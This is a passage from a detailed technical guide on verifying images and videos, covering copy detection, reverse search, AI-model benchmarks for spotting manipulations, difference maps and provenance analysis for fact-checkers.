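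In 2021, Douze and colleagues described Facebook's system, which computed several fingerprints of each uploaded image, including perceptual hashes and learned descriptors. It searched for billions of images a day in a database of hundreds of millions. With 2 billion uploads and 300 million stored images, for example, the system would compare 6 × 10^17 pairs a day, and a false match rate of one in a trillion would produce 600,000 false matches daily. Keeping them to 600 a day would require a rate of one in 10^15.

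When a moderator identifies a new harmful image, the platform may also search for earlier copies among everything people have already uploaded, which can mean hundreds of billions or even trillions of fingerprints. At an error rate of one false match per trillion comparisons, each search of a trillion fingerprints returns about one false match.

Douze and colleagues give the system's size but no error rate. They say that organisations using copy detection prefer to keep their methods obscure because users try to evade detection. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how well matching works in practice. The contest's results are a poor substitute because its alterations were deliberately harder to match than typical ones.

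If a forger has changed one small part of a genuine photograph, the fake and the original are near-duplicates, so a platform that labels every close match of a known fake may label the original too. Someone should compare the two pictures before the platform applies the label, or the platform should store both and label an upload only when it is closer to the fake.

### Evading and forcing matches

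Someone who knows how a fingerprint works can alter a picture almost invisibly so that it no longer matches its original, or make an unrelated picture match a stored one, for instance to borrow its credentials. Kazempourradi and colleagues did both in tests. Learned copy detectors, which are the best at recognising altered copies, were also the easiest to trick into a false match, and perceptual hashes were much harder to trick this way. Singhi and colleagues trained DinoHash to resist such tampering, and it held up far better than the unprotected methods they compared it with, though it still often failed.

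A forced match is easy to expose, since anyone who compares the two pictures will see that they are unrelated. Evasion is harder to notice because the search finds nothing, as it would if the archive had never held the original. Platforms make evasion easier by immediately telling users that an upload has been blocked, so users can adjust the file and try again.

Tampering aimed at one kind of fingerprint often has little effect on another. In the 2021 contest, such tampering hurt matching less than crops and overlays did, probably because many entrants combined several networks. An archive that stores both a perceptual hash and a learned descriptor for each item is therefore harder to evade, and the hash adds only 32 bytes per picture.

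## Searching the open web for the source

If a checker doesn't know who might have the original, they have to search the open web. Investigators call this open-source intelligence, or OSINT, because it relies on material that anyone can obtain.

*Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) lists five questions for a checker to answer, taken from existing guides for journalists. One of its examples is a photo posted as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia.

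| Question | How a checker can answer it | The Ethiopian photo |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: has anyone used it before? | Reverse image search | Yes |
| Source: who made it? | Earlier copies, social media profiles, interviews | Addis Standard |
| Date: when? | Embedded metadata, earlier copies, sun and weather | 16 August 2019 |
| Location: where? | Landmarks, road signs, street imagery | Hurso Training Center, Ethiopia |
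| Motivation: why? | The original caption, or the author | To show a joint US-Ethiopian military exercise |

Two of these answers are imprecise. Addis Standard, an Ethiopian news outlet, posted the photo, but its caption about US Army soldiers suggests that somebody else took it. The date, 16 August 2019, is when the outlet posted it, and the photo may have been taken earlier. The post was enough to disprove the claim, since the war began in November 2020, but not enough for someone who needed the camera file.

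Tonglet and colleagues collected 1,676 images fact-checked by organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Of the fact-checking articles, 86% mentioned reverse image search, while fewer than 2% mentioned geolocation (working out where a picture was taken). The researchers counted keywords, so they would have missed an article that named the street without using a geolocation keyword.

### The search in order

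In October 2026, two days after protests in France ended in looting, an X user posted two pictures side by side. One was a close-up of a woman in front of a shop with a broken window. The other seemed to show her holding a sign that read "Refugees welcome here". A US fact check, Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026), traces both pictures to their sources. A checker would investigate a post like this in roughly the following order.

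1. Save the post, because its author may delete it. Lead Stories put a copy in the Wayback Machine. The replies are worth reading too, since somebody may already have recognised the scene.

2. Extract still pictures. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) warned that no free tool could search for a whole clip, so checkers search for key frames, usually one sharp frame from each shot. They should include the video's thumbnail, which search engines are more likely to have indexed. If a post combines several pictures, as this one did, search for each separately.

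3. Run each picture through several search engines. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2020) recommends Yandex, Bing, TinEye and Baidu as well as Google, and cites a comparison in which Yandex was best at faces, landscapes and objects. That ranking is probably out of date, but the engines still cover different pages. A browser extension, Bellingcat's *Search by Image*, can open the results from Google Lens, Bing, Yandex and TinEye together.

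4. Sort the results. The fact-checking program in Xu, Fan and colleagues' *RW-Post* (2026) puts them into three groups: near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated pictures. Among the near-duplicates, look for the oldest, and confirm its date with an archived copy of the page if the publisher hasn't blocked the archive. A web page can carry an old date and a newer picture.

5. Search by text, using names, places and any visible words. The sign named Stand Up To Racism, which is a British organisation, so the picture probably didn't come from Paris. The original was on Alamy, a stock-photo site, with a caption placing it near the French embassy in London on 17 June 2016. It showed a different woman in the same blue sweater among the same signs.

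6. Contact whoever seems to have made the file. AFP journalists traced a fake photo with over a million views to a web developer in the Philippines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI's blind spot*.

The search terms in step 5 matter a lot. Searching for "refugees sign Paris riots" would mostly have found more copies of the false post. It is better to search for details that the forger probably left alone, such as the organisation's name.

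Asking the person who posted an image can settle a case in a day. In November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of his father watching football, and OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur family photos in the background, and posted a second version with those photos blocked out. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that this version had no watermark. The explanation is convincing, although the second version was also edited and Khanna had the most at stake. In a more serious dispute, a fact-checker should ask to see the camera file in private.

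### Fixing the place and the time

If no earlier copy turns up, a checker can still test whether the picture fits the claimed place and date. For the place, they compare fixed details such as rooflines, road markings and signs with street-level imagery. Details that occur in only one place are the most useful. In a video from the Paris protests, an employee's uniform had the logo of the supermarket chain Franprix. This was consistent with the location the uploader had given, but the logo alone could not confirm it because the chain has many branches.

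An investigator can use shadows to test the claimed date of an image. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. At midday in northern Europe, that angle is 90° minus the latitude, plus the sun's declination, which ranges from about −23° in December to +23° in June.

If the woman with the sign was 1.7 metres tall and stood on level ground, her shadow in Paris on 17 October would have been at least 2.7 metres long, because the sun there rises no higher than about 32° that day. In London on 17 June the sun reaches about 62°, so her shadow could have been as short as 0.9 metres. A one-metre shadow would therefore rule out Paris in October, but a three-metre shadow would not rule out London in June, because shadows are longer in the morning and evening. The sun also reaches the same angle on other dates, so shadows are more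 useful for ruling out a claimed time than for finding the true one.

Weather records work in much the same way. Dry pavements in an image are hard to reconcile with a record of steady rain that day, though a single shower may have missed the street.

AI chatbots can suggest where to look. In August 2025, Bellingcat investigators tested 24 models on 20 of their own holiday photos and scored the answers from 0 to 10 (GIJN, *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*). Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to identify a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model, and most models invented at least one answer. These results are more than a year old, so current models may rank quite differently. Invented answers do limited harm here, because a checker can compare the suggested street with a map in a few minutes.

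### Other footage of the same event

Footage from a second camera can confirm that an event happened and show what took place outside the first camera's view or before it started recording. The close-up in the French post was a genuine still from a video of the protests, in which the woman argues with the crowd and holds no sign. The video was weaker evidence than the photo on Alamy, because she might have picked up a sign later, while the Alamy photo showed where the sign had come from.

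The checker first has to check that the second clip isn't a cropped or mirrored copy of the first. When two cameras stand in different places, nearby objects shift against the background. A lamp post might stand to the left of a doorway in one clip and to the right of it in the other, a change that cropping can't produce.

The next step is to line the clips up in time, using something sudden that both recorded. Suppose a window breaks 12.0 seconds into clip A and 47.5 seconds into clip B. Anything in A should then appear in B with a timestamp 35.5 seconds later, so a gunshot at 20.0 seconds in A should be audible at 55.5 seconds in B. Silence there suggests that someone altered one of the clips. The gunshot may be a few tenths of a second early or late, because sound takes about 0.3 seconds to travel 100 metres.

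Two clips from the same uploader are much weaker evidence than clips from two strangers, since one person could have generated or staged both. Several independent clips that agree on small, irrelevant details, such as the order in which cars pass, are very hard to fake. But they can't show that every frame of the suspect clip is genuine, because comparing the clips would miss an edit to something that appears only in that clip.

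### The Verification Plugin

Many fact-checkers keep the tools for these steps in one place. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verification Plugin, a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users. The plugin's developers include the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP. Given the address of a post, its Verification Assistant extracts the text, pictures and videos and recommends tools for each. The video tools include key frames, thumbnails and a deepfake detector, and the image tools include a magnifier, a text reader, a geolocation tool and a check for C2PA data.

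The Assistant also searches for each picture in the Database of Known Fakes, a collection of material that trusted organisations have already debunked. It uses the kind of image matching that archives use to find originals, and shows any match as a warning. This can save checkers from repeating an investigation, but they still need to read the old article because the matched picture may be real. Many debunked posts are genuine photos with false captions.

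In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, the Assistant scored 3.56 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. This score doesn't measure how many more sources users find with the Assistant.

### How often a search finds the original

The best measurement for video comes from the EVID-Bench test. For *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 222 misleading videos from public footage, mostly from YouTube. In 72 of them, they used AI tools to swap faces, insert generated scenes or change objects. Professional editors made the other 150 entirely from genuine footage, by cutting and reordering one video or splicing several together.

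For each video, the researchers ran 16 evenly spaced frames through Google Lens and kept the first ten results for each frame, up to 160 web addresses in all. These included the original for only 26% of the videos. The researchers also had AI models analyze the video, write a text search, compare the results and try again, looking at no more than six candidates. GPT-5.5 found the original for 60% of the videos, Claude Opus 4.6 for 54%, and the Gemini and Qwen models for between 23% and 32%.

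Google Lens did badly because search engines mainly index a video's thumbnail and cover image, and seldom its frames. A text search can use the title and description, so a checker looking for the source of a video should put at least as much effort into text search as into reverse image search. Using both would have found between 60% and 86% of the originals, depending on how many were found by both methods.

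Reverse search works better for pictures. In the dataset from India, Kenya and South Sudan, one Google engine found earlier copies of 66.2% of the images known to have them. This may underestimate the engine's ability, because the researchers counted only pages that their software could read and excluded other fact checks. It may also overestimate how well the engine would do on new cases, because a fact-checker had already found an earlier copy of each of these images.

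In both tests an original was online in every case, which favours the searcher. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) notes that reverse search is less effective for pictures that ordinary users post on social media than for widely published ones.

### Explaining what changed

Yu and colleagues also asked the models to state what was false about each video. Each video had three to five false points, and a model was counted as fully explaining a video only if it identified all of them. Three of the nine models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers by majority vote. Three researchers with video-editing experience did the same task on 54 of the videos and could search the web.

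| Type of edit | GPT-5.5, points identified | GPT-5.5, videos fully explained | People, points identified | People, videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 14% | 6% | 65% | 44% |
| Cuts and reordering | 68% | 49% | 62% | 39% |
| Splices of several videos | 89% | 73% | 48% | 28% |
| All | 61% | 43% | 58% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of nine models, with a total of 43.24%, but its performance was very uneven. It identified between 11% and 17% of the points for each type of AI-made edit. The models often detected that a generated scene didn't belong but misidentified it as footage from another real video, and they often missed changed objects entirely. People did far better than the models on AI-made edits but worse on splices, perhaps because tracing several sources takes patience and people can get bored. The human test had only 18 videos of each type, so the exact gaps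 are uncertain.

Finding the original and explaining the fake were partly separate skills. Qwen3-VL found the original for 23% of the videos but fully explained 33%. If both figures cover the same videos, it explained at least a tenth of them without the original, presumably by working from related footage or guessing. A fact-checker couldn't publish such an explanation without finding the proof. GPT-5.5, by contrast, found the original for more videos than it could explain.

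More searching didn't always help. In a first-aid video where three instructors' faces had been replaced, one model found the original within six rounds of searching and identified all three swaps. With eight rounds, it also found an unrelated first-aid tutorial, began comparing the video with that instead, and identified only one swap. A person can make the same mistake, so it helps to confirm that two videos show the same occasion before listing their differences.

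### Why EVID-Bench can't rank search against blind detection

The researchers kept a video only if neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.5 could detect the deception without searching. For an AI-made edit, both models had to miss the edit when they examined the video. For the other videos, both had to accept the false story. Because of this selection, the two models' blind score on the finished test is close to zero.

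Suppose an editor makes 100 fakes and a blind detector catches 70. If a benchmark keeps only the other 30, the detector scores zero on it, and any method that explains even one video looks better. EVID-Bench therefore doesn't show that search catches 43% of fakes in general and blind detection none. The selection also affects the comparison between people and models, because the AI-made videos had to fool the models in particular.

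Yu and colleagues ran two ordinary image detectors, AIDE and UnivFD, on 64 frames from each video. The detectors caught almost nothing when flagging a video required a high average score or high scores on at least half the frames. When one suspicious frame was enough, UnivFD flagged 69% of the AI-made edits but also 78% of 60 genuine videos, and AIDE flagged 71% of the edits and 55% of the genuine videos. The filter hadn't used these detectors, so the test didn't guarantee their failure in the same way. But both date from 2024 or earlier, and they were unlikely to catch the 150 videos that contained no generated frames.

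The 60 genuine videos also showed how often the search method raises false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly found something false in three of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in ten. Most of these errors were on home videos and product reviews, probably because people cut them so freely. The published results for this check don't include GPT-5.5, the best performer, so its false alarm rate is unclear.

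### AI agents that check pictures

In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates a picture in up to 24 steps. It can search the web, run a reverse image search, read pages and compare pictures. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites so that the agent couldn't copy a verdict. They tested it on 1,527 pictures, running it with several AI models.

In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of true pictures that a model accepted and the share of false pictures that it rejected, so guessing gets 50%. A "supported" answer has the right verdict and enough evidence for it.

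| Model | Accuracy, looking only | Accuracy, searching | Supported, looking only | Supported, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |

Searching made the models' verdicts only slightly more accurate, but it gave them evidence to support those verdicts. This matters more to a fact-checker, because readers have no reason to trust a verdict without evidence. After extra training, the small Qwen model reached 79.1% accuracy, and 52.3% of its answers were supported. That share fell to 35.9% without web search and to 40.0% without the image searches. The trained model's narrow lead over GPT-5.5 may not mean much, because Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers and had also helped to train the Qwen model.

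EviScene checks whether the scene in a picture matches reality, regardless of how the picture was made. It counts an AI-generated picture of a real event as true. A favourable verdict therefore doesn't authenticate a photograph, and a newsroom would have to check its authenticity separately.

*WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) tested models on 1,000 pairs of pictures, each an original and a copy with one fact changed. A model saw the pictures separately and had to get both right, so giving the same answer every time, as two of the detectors did, could not produce a good score. Without searching, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 32.2%. Searching raised Kimi K2.6 from 12.9% to 26.9%, but raised a smaller model by only about one percentage point.

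Ordinary chatbots did badly in earlier tests. In CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), researchers at Columbia University asked seven chatbots about ten news photos, and only 14 of 280 queries produced the correct place, date and photographer. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description. Grok said a photo of a flood in Valencia was taken in Venice because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months of its own trial, including cases where chatbots called an AI-generated picture of a plane window real. The 2026 agents are clearly better, but about half of their answers still lack adequate support.

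### When the search finds nothing

In its response to the Columbia researchers, GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy at any news outlet or agency. The photo was genuine and widely published, but the search had missed it.

Even a perfect search would find nothing for some genuine files. If a witness films an explosion and posts the video ten minutes later, there is no earlier copy online. A checker should expect an empty result for both new, authentic footage and a fabricated scene, so that result does little to distinguish them.

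An empty search result isn't strong evidence that no older original exists online. If the chance that one exists was 50% before the search, an empty result from Google Lens, which had 26% recall on EVID-Bench, would lower it only to 43%. An empty result from a text search as good as GPT-5.5's would lower it to 29%. The drop would be smaller for footage posted under a vague title or in a language the checker didn't try.

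The agent built by Chen and colleagues marks a detail as contradicted only when it finds applicable evidence that conflicts with the picture, so it does not treat an empty search as a contradiction.

Failing to find one file in a search is much weaker evidence than finding no record of an event that should have left many, such as the supposed downing of a satellite by an Iranian missile.

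## Comparing the file with its original

When a search turns up a likely original, the checker still has to find out how the two files differ and whether the differences matter. The checker usually first confirms that both files show the same recording, then lines them up, matches their size and colour, subtracts one from the other, and separates harmless differences from edits.

It helps to open both files with the same program on the same computer, because two machines can get slightly different pixels from one file. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that two common types of processor converted colours slightly differently, enough to change the bits of a hidden watermark.

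### Confirming that both files show the same recording

Two genuine photographs taken a second apart can be mistaken for an original and a forgery. If a minister lifted a hand between them, subtracting one image from the other will show differences where the hand was and where it moved. Counting matching corners won't reveal that these are separate photographs if the camera was on a tripod, because nearly all the corners still line up.

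The checker should compare details that nobody would bother to control, such as the folds in a jacket, a half-closed eye or the people at the edge of the frame. If the file is a copy with one edit, these details match the original everywhere outside the edit, but if the two are separate photographs, small differences appear all over the scene.

Moreira, Bharati and colleagues (2018), in *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*, call the source of a picture's background the host and the source of an object pasted into it the donor. The edit is where the suspect picture differs from the host, which it matches almost everywhere else, or where it agrees with the donor, which it matches only in the pasted object. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Webly-Supervised Image Manipulation Localization via Category-Aware Auto-Annotation*, built software that first sorts each pair of suspect picture and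 original by whether the original is the host or the donor, then uses a different network for each type.

### Lining up the frames

Software aligns the two pictures by matching details, as it does when it checks an archive's shortlist. Suppose a window corner is 500 pixels from the left and 300 from the top of the original, and 136 from the left and 84 from the top of the suspect copy. The tip of a flagpole is at 1,300 and 700 in the original, and at 456 and 244 in the copy.

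The two points are 800 pixels apart horizontally in the original and 320 in the copy, so someone shrank the picture to 40% of its size. The window corner is 136 pixels from the left edge of the copy, which is 136 ÷ 0.4 = 340 pixels at full size. It is 500 pixels from the left edge of the original, so someone also cropped 160 pixels off that side. The same calculation for the height gives a crop of 90 pixels off the top.

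Two points are enough for this calculation, but one might lie on an object the forger moved. Software therefore uses hundreds of points, finds the shift and scale that fit most of them, and ignores the rest, which are sometimes the first clue to the edit.

Alignment has to be accurate to a fraction of a pixel. Where a white shirt meets a dark jacket, brightness might change by 200 levels from one pixel to the next. A half-pixel error there produces a difference of about 100, and the difference map shows outlines around objects throughout the scene.

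Video also needs alignment in time. If the original has 25 frames a second and the copy has 30, about one frame in six of the copy is a repeat or a blend. The checker should match frames by the moment they show, not by frame number. A head moving at 100 pixels a second travels 4 pixels between frames at 25 frames a second, so comparing neighbouring frames by mistake can make a genuine face look edited.

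### Matching size and colour

The two pictures must be the same size before anyone can subtract them. Shrinking the larger one is better than enlarging the smaller one, because enlarging can't restore lost detail. But shrinking may remove a small edit, so the checker should also look at the full-size original beside the copy.

Apps and editors often change brightness and contrast. If patches with brightness levels of 50 and 200 in the original have levels of 65 and 185 in the copy, each level in the copy is 0.8 times the original level, plus 25. Applying that formula to the original removes the difference. The checker should calculate the formula from many parts of the picture, since a large edit could distort it.

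Colour matching can also hide a manipulation. If someone darkens a daytime photograph so that it seems to show a night raid, only the brightness has changed, and colour matching will undo that. The checker should therefore record how much correction the copy needed and ask whether the difference in colour or brightness would change what a viewer believes.

### Making the difference map

Suppose recompression has changed each pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 picture by 3 levels on average, and someone has edited a 100 by 100 patch, which differs from the original by 25 levels. The patch is only 1% of the picture, so the average difference over the whole picture is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 25 = 3.22. A program that reported only this average would give 3 for a harmless copy and 3.22 for the forgery, which are too close to tell apart.

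If the program divides the picture into 100 blocks of 100 by 100 pixels instead, the block with the edit averages 25 and the others about 3. Even if the patch lies across the corner where four blocks meet, each of those blocks averages 8.5, nearly three times the normal level.

An edit of 10 by 10 pixels would again go undetected, because it would raise its block's average only to 3.22. Smaller blocks would reveal it, but they also cause more false alarms. A map with blocks of 10 by 10 pixels has 10,000 blocks, and if ordinary compression pushes one in a thousand past the threshold, the map will flag ten unedited blocks.

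Leaves, hair and lettering also change more under compression than a plain wall does, so one threshold for the whole picture will tend to flag trees that nobody has edited. To avoid this, the checker can compress the original the way the copy seems to have been compressed, measure how much each block changes, and look for blocks in the copy that differ from the original by much more than that amount.

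In their own tests of edits, Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold so that software wrongly flagged 1% of the pixels in unedited pictures. In the example above, that would be about 10,000 pixels, as many as the forger changed. The errors would usually still look different from the edit, since an edit makes a solid patch while errors tend to be scattered or follow outlines.

### How much the original helps

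Qu and colleagues measured how well several methods marked the edited area, using hand-made forgeries from the web and their originals. The score is intersection over union, which is the area that both the method and the true answer mark, divided by the area that either marks. A method that marks the whole edit and an equally large area of untouched picture gets 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
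| Mark every pixel that differs at all | 0.079 |
| Mark pixels that differ by more than an automatic threshold | 0.497 |
| Neural network, given only the forged picture | 0.408 |
| Same network, given both pictures and the difference map | 0.835 |

The first method found 98.7% of the edited pixels, but only 15.9% of the pixels it marked had been edited, because the pictures had picked up noise as they circulated online. The network did better partly because it could recognise objects. It could learn that a faint outline around every building is noise and that a difference filling the shape of one person probably isn't.

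The table overstates the advantage of comparison over the best blind methods. A blind detector that Qu and colleagues trained on 246,212 forged pictures scored 0.698 on the full collection from which the test pictures came. That result isn't strictly comparable with those in the table, because the software that labelled the training pictures had learned from part of the same collection. The software marked the edits by comparing forged pictures with their originals, so even the blind detector's improvement came from comparison.

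Finding an object copied from a donor is harder, and the score there was 0.744. It rose to 0.912 when the researchers kept only the answers that looked confident, but they had to discard more than half.

### SImProv, from search to heatmap

In *SImProv*, Black, Bui and colleagues (2023) describe a complete system for tracing a picture to its original and showing what changed. They point out that these two goals conflict, because the search has to recognise the original despite any edits, while the comparison has to react to those edits. Training one model to do both would be extremely difficult, so they divided the work into three stages.

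1. **Search.** A network turns each picture into 256 numbers, which the system compresses to 128 bits. It returns the 100 closest pictures in about 40 milliseconds. At this size, the codes for 100 million pictures take up only 1.6 gigabytes.
2. **Re-ranking.** A slower network looks at the suspect picture together with each of the 100 candidates and estimates whether they are versions of the same picture. Another network reads all 100 scores and picks one candidate or none. This takes about 400 milliseconds.
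3. **Comparison.** The system estimates how far each part of the picture has moved and warps the suspect copy to fit the original. A network then examines both, classifies the copy as harmless or manipulated, and draws a heatmap of the manipulated area.

The comparator learned what to ignore from its training examples. The researchers took pictures that people had altered for Photoshop contests on Reddit, then added harmless damage such as noise, compression, padding and warping. The correct heatmap marked only people's alterations, so training penalised the comparator whenever it reacted to the damage.

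In a test with 2 million pictures, the system ranked the original first for 97.5% of harmlessly changed copies and 91.7% of manipulated ones. For copies with both kinds of change, the figure was 91.4%, compared with 80.6% for the search stage alone. Re-ranking could have raised it to at most 92.7%, because that was how often the search included the original among its 100 candidates. Improving the search would therefore help more than improving the re-ranker.

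With 100 million artworks, the system still found the original of a resized copy 99.9% of the time, but resizing is an easy test.

SImProv's comparator separated manipulated copies from harmless ones with an average precision of 97.9% when the manipulated copies also had harmless damage. An earlier version by the same group scored 88.1%. SImProv's heatmaps scored 0.565 for overlap with the true edits. Subtracting the aligned pictures scored 0.231, and the blind detector MantraNet scored 0.061. When crowdworkers chose the clearest heatmap for each picture, they picked SImProv's 84.6% of the time.

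The heatmap has only 7 by 7 cells. On a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, so the edited patch in the earlier example would fill about half a cell. Marking exactly the right cell would score only 0.49. Such a map can show a checker where to look, but not the exact outline of an edit.

Another limitation is that the comparator was trained on contest entries, which are meant to be funny and usually have obvious edits, so it may do worse on a changed date or a missing badge. Fact-checkers can't easily test this because the system's code is not available, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues.

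### Asking an AI model what changed

A heatmap shows where two pictures differ, but a checker also has to say what changed. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can attempt this. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 of them with 1,756 questions. Each question showed two similar pictures and offered four answers: the real difference, two false ones and "no difference".

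Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 89.6% overall and 92.8% on changed lettering. Added or removed objects were harder, and no model scored above 79.6% on them.

Even that 79.6% probably overstates how well the models compare pictures. Wan and colleagues found that a program that never saw the pictures could pick the right answer to 61.2% of the added-or-removed questions from the capital letters and punctuation in the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 61.7% on the same questions. The models may not have used such clues, but the test can't show how much of their score came from looking at the pictures.

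Some models missed changes that affected the whole picture. Grok 4.3 noticed added noise only 5.3% of the time and smoothed textures 15.3% of the time, mostly answering that the pictures were the same. Ignoring noise is often useful to a fact-checker because compression produces it, but ignoring smoothed skin is riskier because smoothing can make a face look years younger.

Every pair in the test contained a real change, so the results don't show how often a model wrongly reports a difference between a picture and a harmless copy. A newsroom should test this on its own material before relying on a model, because a false accusation of editing can be worse than a missed edit.

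*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set models the harder task of describing one small change in their own words and drawing a box around it in both pictures. Most models, including the strongest commercial ones, failed to do both. This fits the results on EVID-Bench, where models often found the source video but misnamed the change.

A model with 2 billion parameters did much better than far larger ones after Mu and colleagues trained it to work in a fixed order. It first named the changed object, then located it roughly on a ten-by-ten grid, and then wrote the description and the exact bounding box. A checker can do something similar by using a difference map to find the changed area, cropping both pictures to it, and asking the model about the crops. Newer models may need less help.

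Comparison can also work for pictures that a company generated itself. In *Dual-Guard* (2026), the company keeps a compressed numerical version of each picture its generator makes. The software converts a suspect copy to the same form and compares the two in a grid of 16 by 16 blocks. It produces a verdict and a heatmap only if it first confirms from hidden marks in the copy that the picture came from that generator. This would help if somebody generated a harmless scene and edited it by hand.

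### Comparing speech

A checker can compare a clip in which a mayor promises to sell the hospital with the council's camera file, whose hash shows that nobody has altered it since March. The checker runs both through transcription software that gives the time of every word. A second program then aligns the transcripts so that as few words as possible are added, missing or changed.

| Words in the clip | Time in the clip | Time in the camera file | Gap |
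|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for coming" | 0.0 s | 312.0 s | 312.0 s |
| "We will" | 6.0 s | 318.0 s | 312.0 s |
| "sell the hospital" | 6.5 s | 318.8 s | 312.3 s |
| "Good night" | 8.0 s | 341.0 s | 333.0 s |

If the clip were a continuous excerpt, the time gap between matching words in the clip and the camera file would stay the same. It grows by 0.3 seconds after "We will", where the camera file has the word "not". It grows by another 20.7 seconds where, in the camera file, the mayor explains why the hospital would stay open.

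Editors often remove pauses and coughs, so the length of a cut is a poor guide to its importance, and the checker has to listen to the missing audio. The checker should also listen to every difference the software reports, since transcription programs can drop a quiet "not" or turn a stumble into a fluent sentence.

If the camera file doesn't contain the words "sell the hospital", but its pictures match the clip everywhere except around the mouth, the clip is probably a lip-sync with a cloned voice. A forger may instead have assembled the sentence from real words spoken at different times. The table would then show phrases that come from the speech out of order, or that match only another recording of the mayor.

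If a clip's speed has been changed, its timing drifts steadily from the original's. For example, if the words at 0, 10 and 20 seconds in the clip occur at 312, 321 and 330 seconds in the camera file, every ten seconds of the clip cover nine seconds of the speech. Someone has slowed it to 90% of its original speed, which can make a speaker sound drunk without changing the transcript. This also lowers the voice by nearly two semitones unless editing software corrects the pitch, so timing is better evidence.

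Once two copies of a recording are aligned in time, a checker can subtract one sound wave from the other. If the alignment is extremely precise, the result should be nearly silent wherever the copies agree. At a pitch of 1,000 hertz, half a wave lasts 0.5 milliseconds, or 24 samples in a recording with 48,000 samples a second. An alignment error of that size doubles the amplitude of sound at that pitch instead of cancelling it.

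Heavy compression also shifts the waves enough to spoil the subtraction, and recordings from two microphones never cancel out. In those cases it is better to compare the spoken words or the spectrograms, which are charts of how loud each pitch is at each moment.

### Working out which file came first

A difference map doesn't show which file came first, so some researchers build a provenance graph, a diagram with an arrow from each picture to every version made from it.

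Moreira and colleagues built an early system of this kind. For each pair of pictures, it lines them up, adjusts the colours of one to match the other, and measures how much the two have in common. It then repeats the process with the roles swapped. The two results usually differ, partly because it is easier to turn a detailed picture into a poor one than the reverse. The system uses this difference to choose the direction of the arrow.

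The system was good at finding related pictures but much worse at getting the arrows right. When it searched a collection that included more than a million unrelated pictures, its first 50 results contained 90.7% of the related ones. The score for arrows combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.353 on test data from NIST, the US standards institute. On pictures from Reddit it scored 0.037, even though the researchers gave it only related pictures.

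Moreira and colleagues attributed the difficulty of reconstructing an image's editing history to missing earlier versions and reversible edits. For example, if one copy is brighter than another, the pixels may not show whether someone brightened one or darkened the other. The researchers recommended adding evidence from metadata and compression.

JPEG compression can leave such evidence. A JPEG file stores a picture as the strengths of many small patterns, with each strength rounded to a multiple of some step. If the camera rounds to multiples of 5, it stores 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If an editor opens the picture and saves it in multiples of 3, these become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. A picture saved only once in multiples of 3 would also contain 3, 12, 18 and 27, so the gaps reveal the earlier save. If the second save rounds to multiples of 20 instead, every multiple appears and there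 are no gaps to reveal the first save.

*Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to use traces like these. The software removes the compression marks from each picture and subtracts the cleaned version from the uncleaned one. The network then uses what is left to predict which picture of the pair was saved an extra time.

The network scored 86.7% for choosing the direction on Reddit, where most pictures were JPEGs. On two sets from NIST it scored 66.8% and 70.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the set with the lower score, about 80% of the related pairs included a picture that wasn't a JPEG. The network was always right when only the contrast had changed, but it was right 72% of the time for tampering, which matters most to a fact-checker.

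The complete system takes about three seconds to trace a picture among 10 million, and it draws far more accurate arrows than earlier systems. Most of that improvement comes from looking up relationships already stored in the database. On one NIST set, the score for arrows was 0.708 with the lookup and 0.118 without it. A picture agency that records its own edits could benefit a lot, but a fact-checker with two unfamiliar files would have to rely on the network alone.

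For files from social media, the number of times each has been saved is weak evidence of which is the original. A platform may recompress both the genuine picture and the fake on upload, and a genuine picture that has passed through several apps can have been saved more times than a recent forgery. A forger can also save the fake in whatever way leaves the more convincing trace.

A copy that a news agency or web archive held before the suspect file appeared provides an independent date, which is usually much stronger evidence of which file came first than a network's prediction. If dated copies make a checker 90% sure that one file came first, and a network that is right 72% of the time disagrees, the checker should still be about 78% sure.

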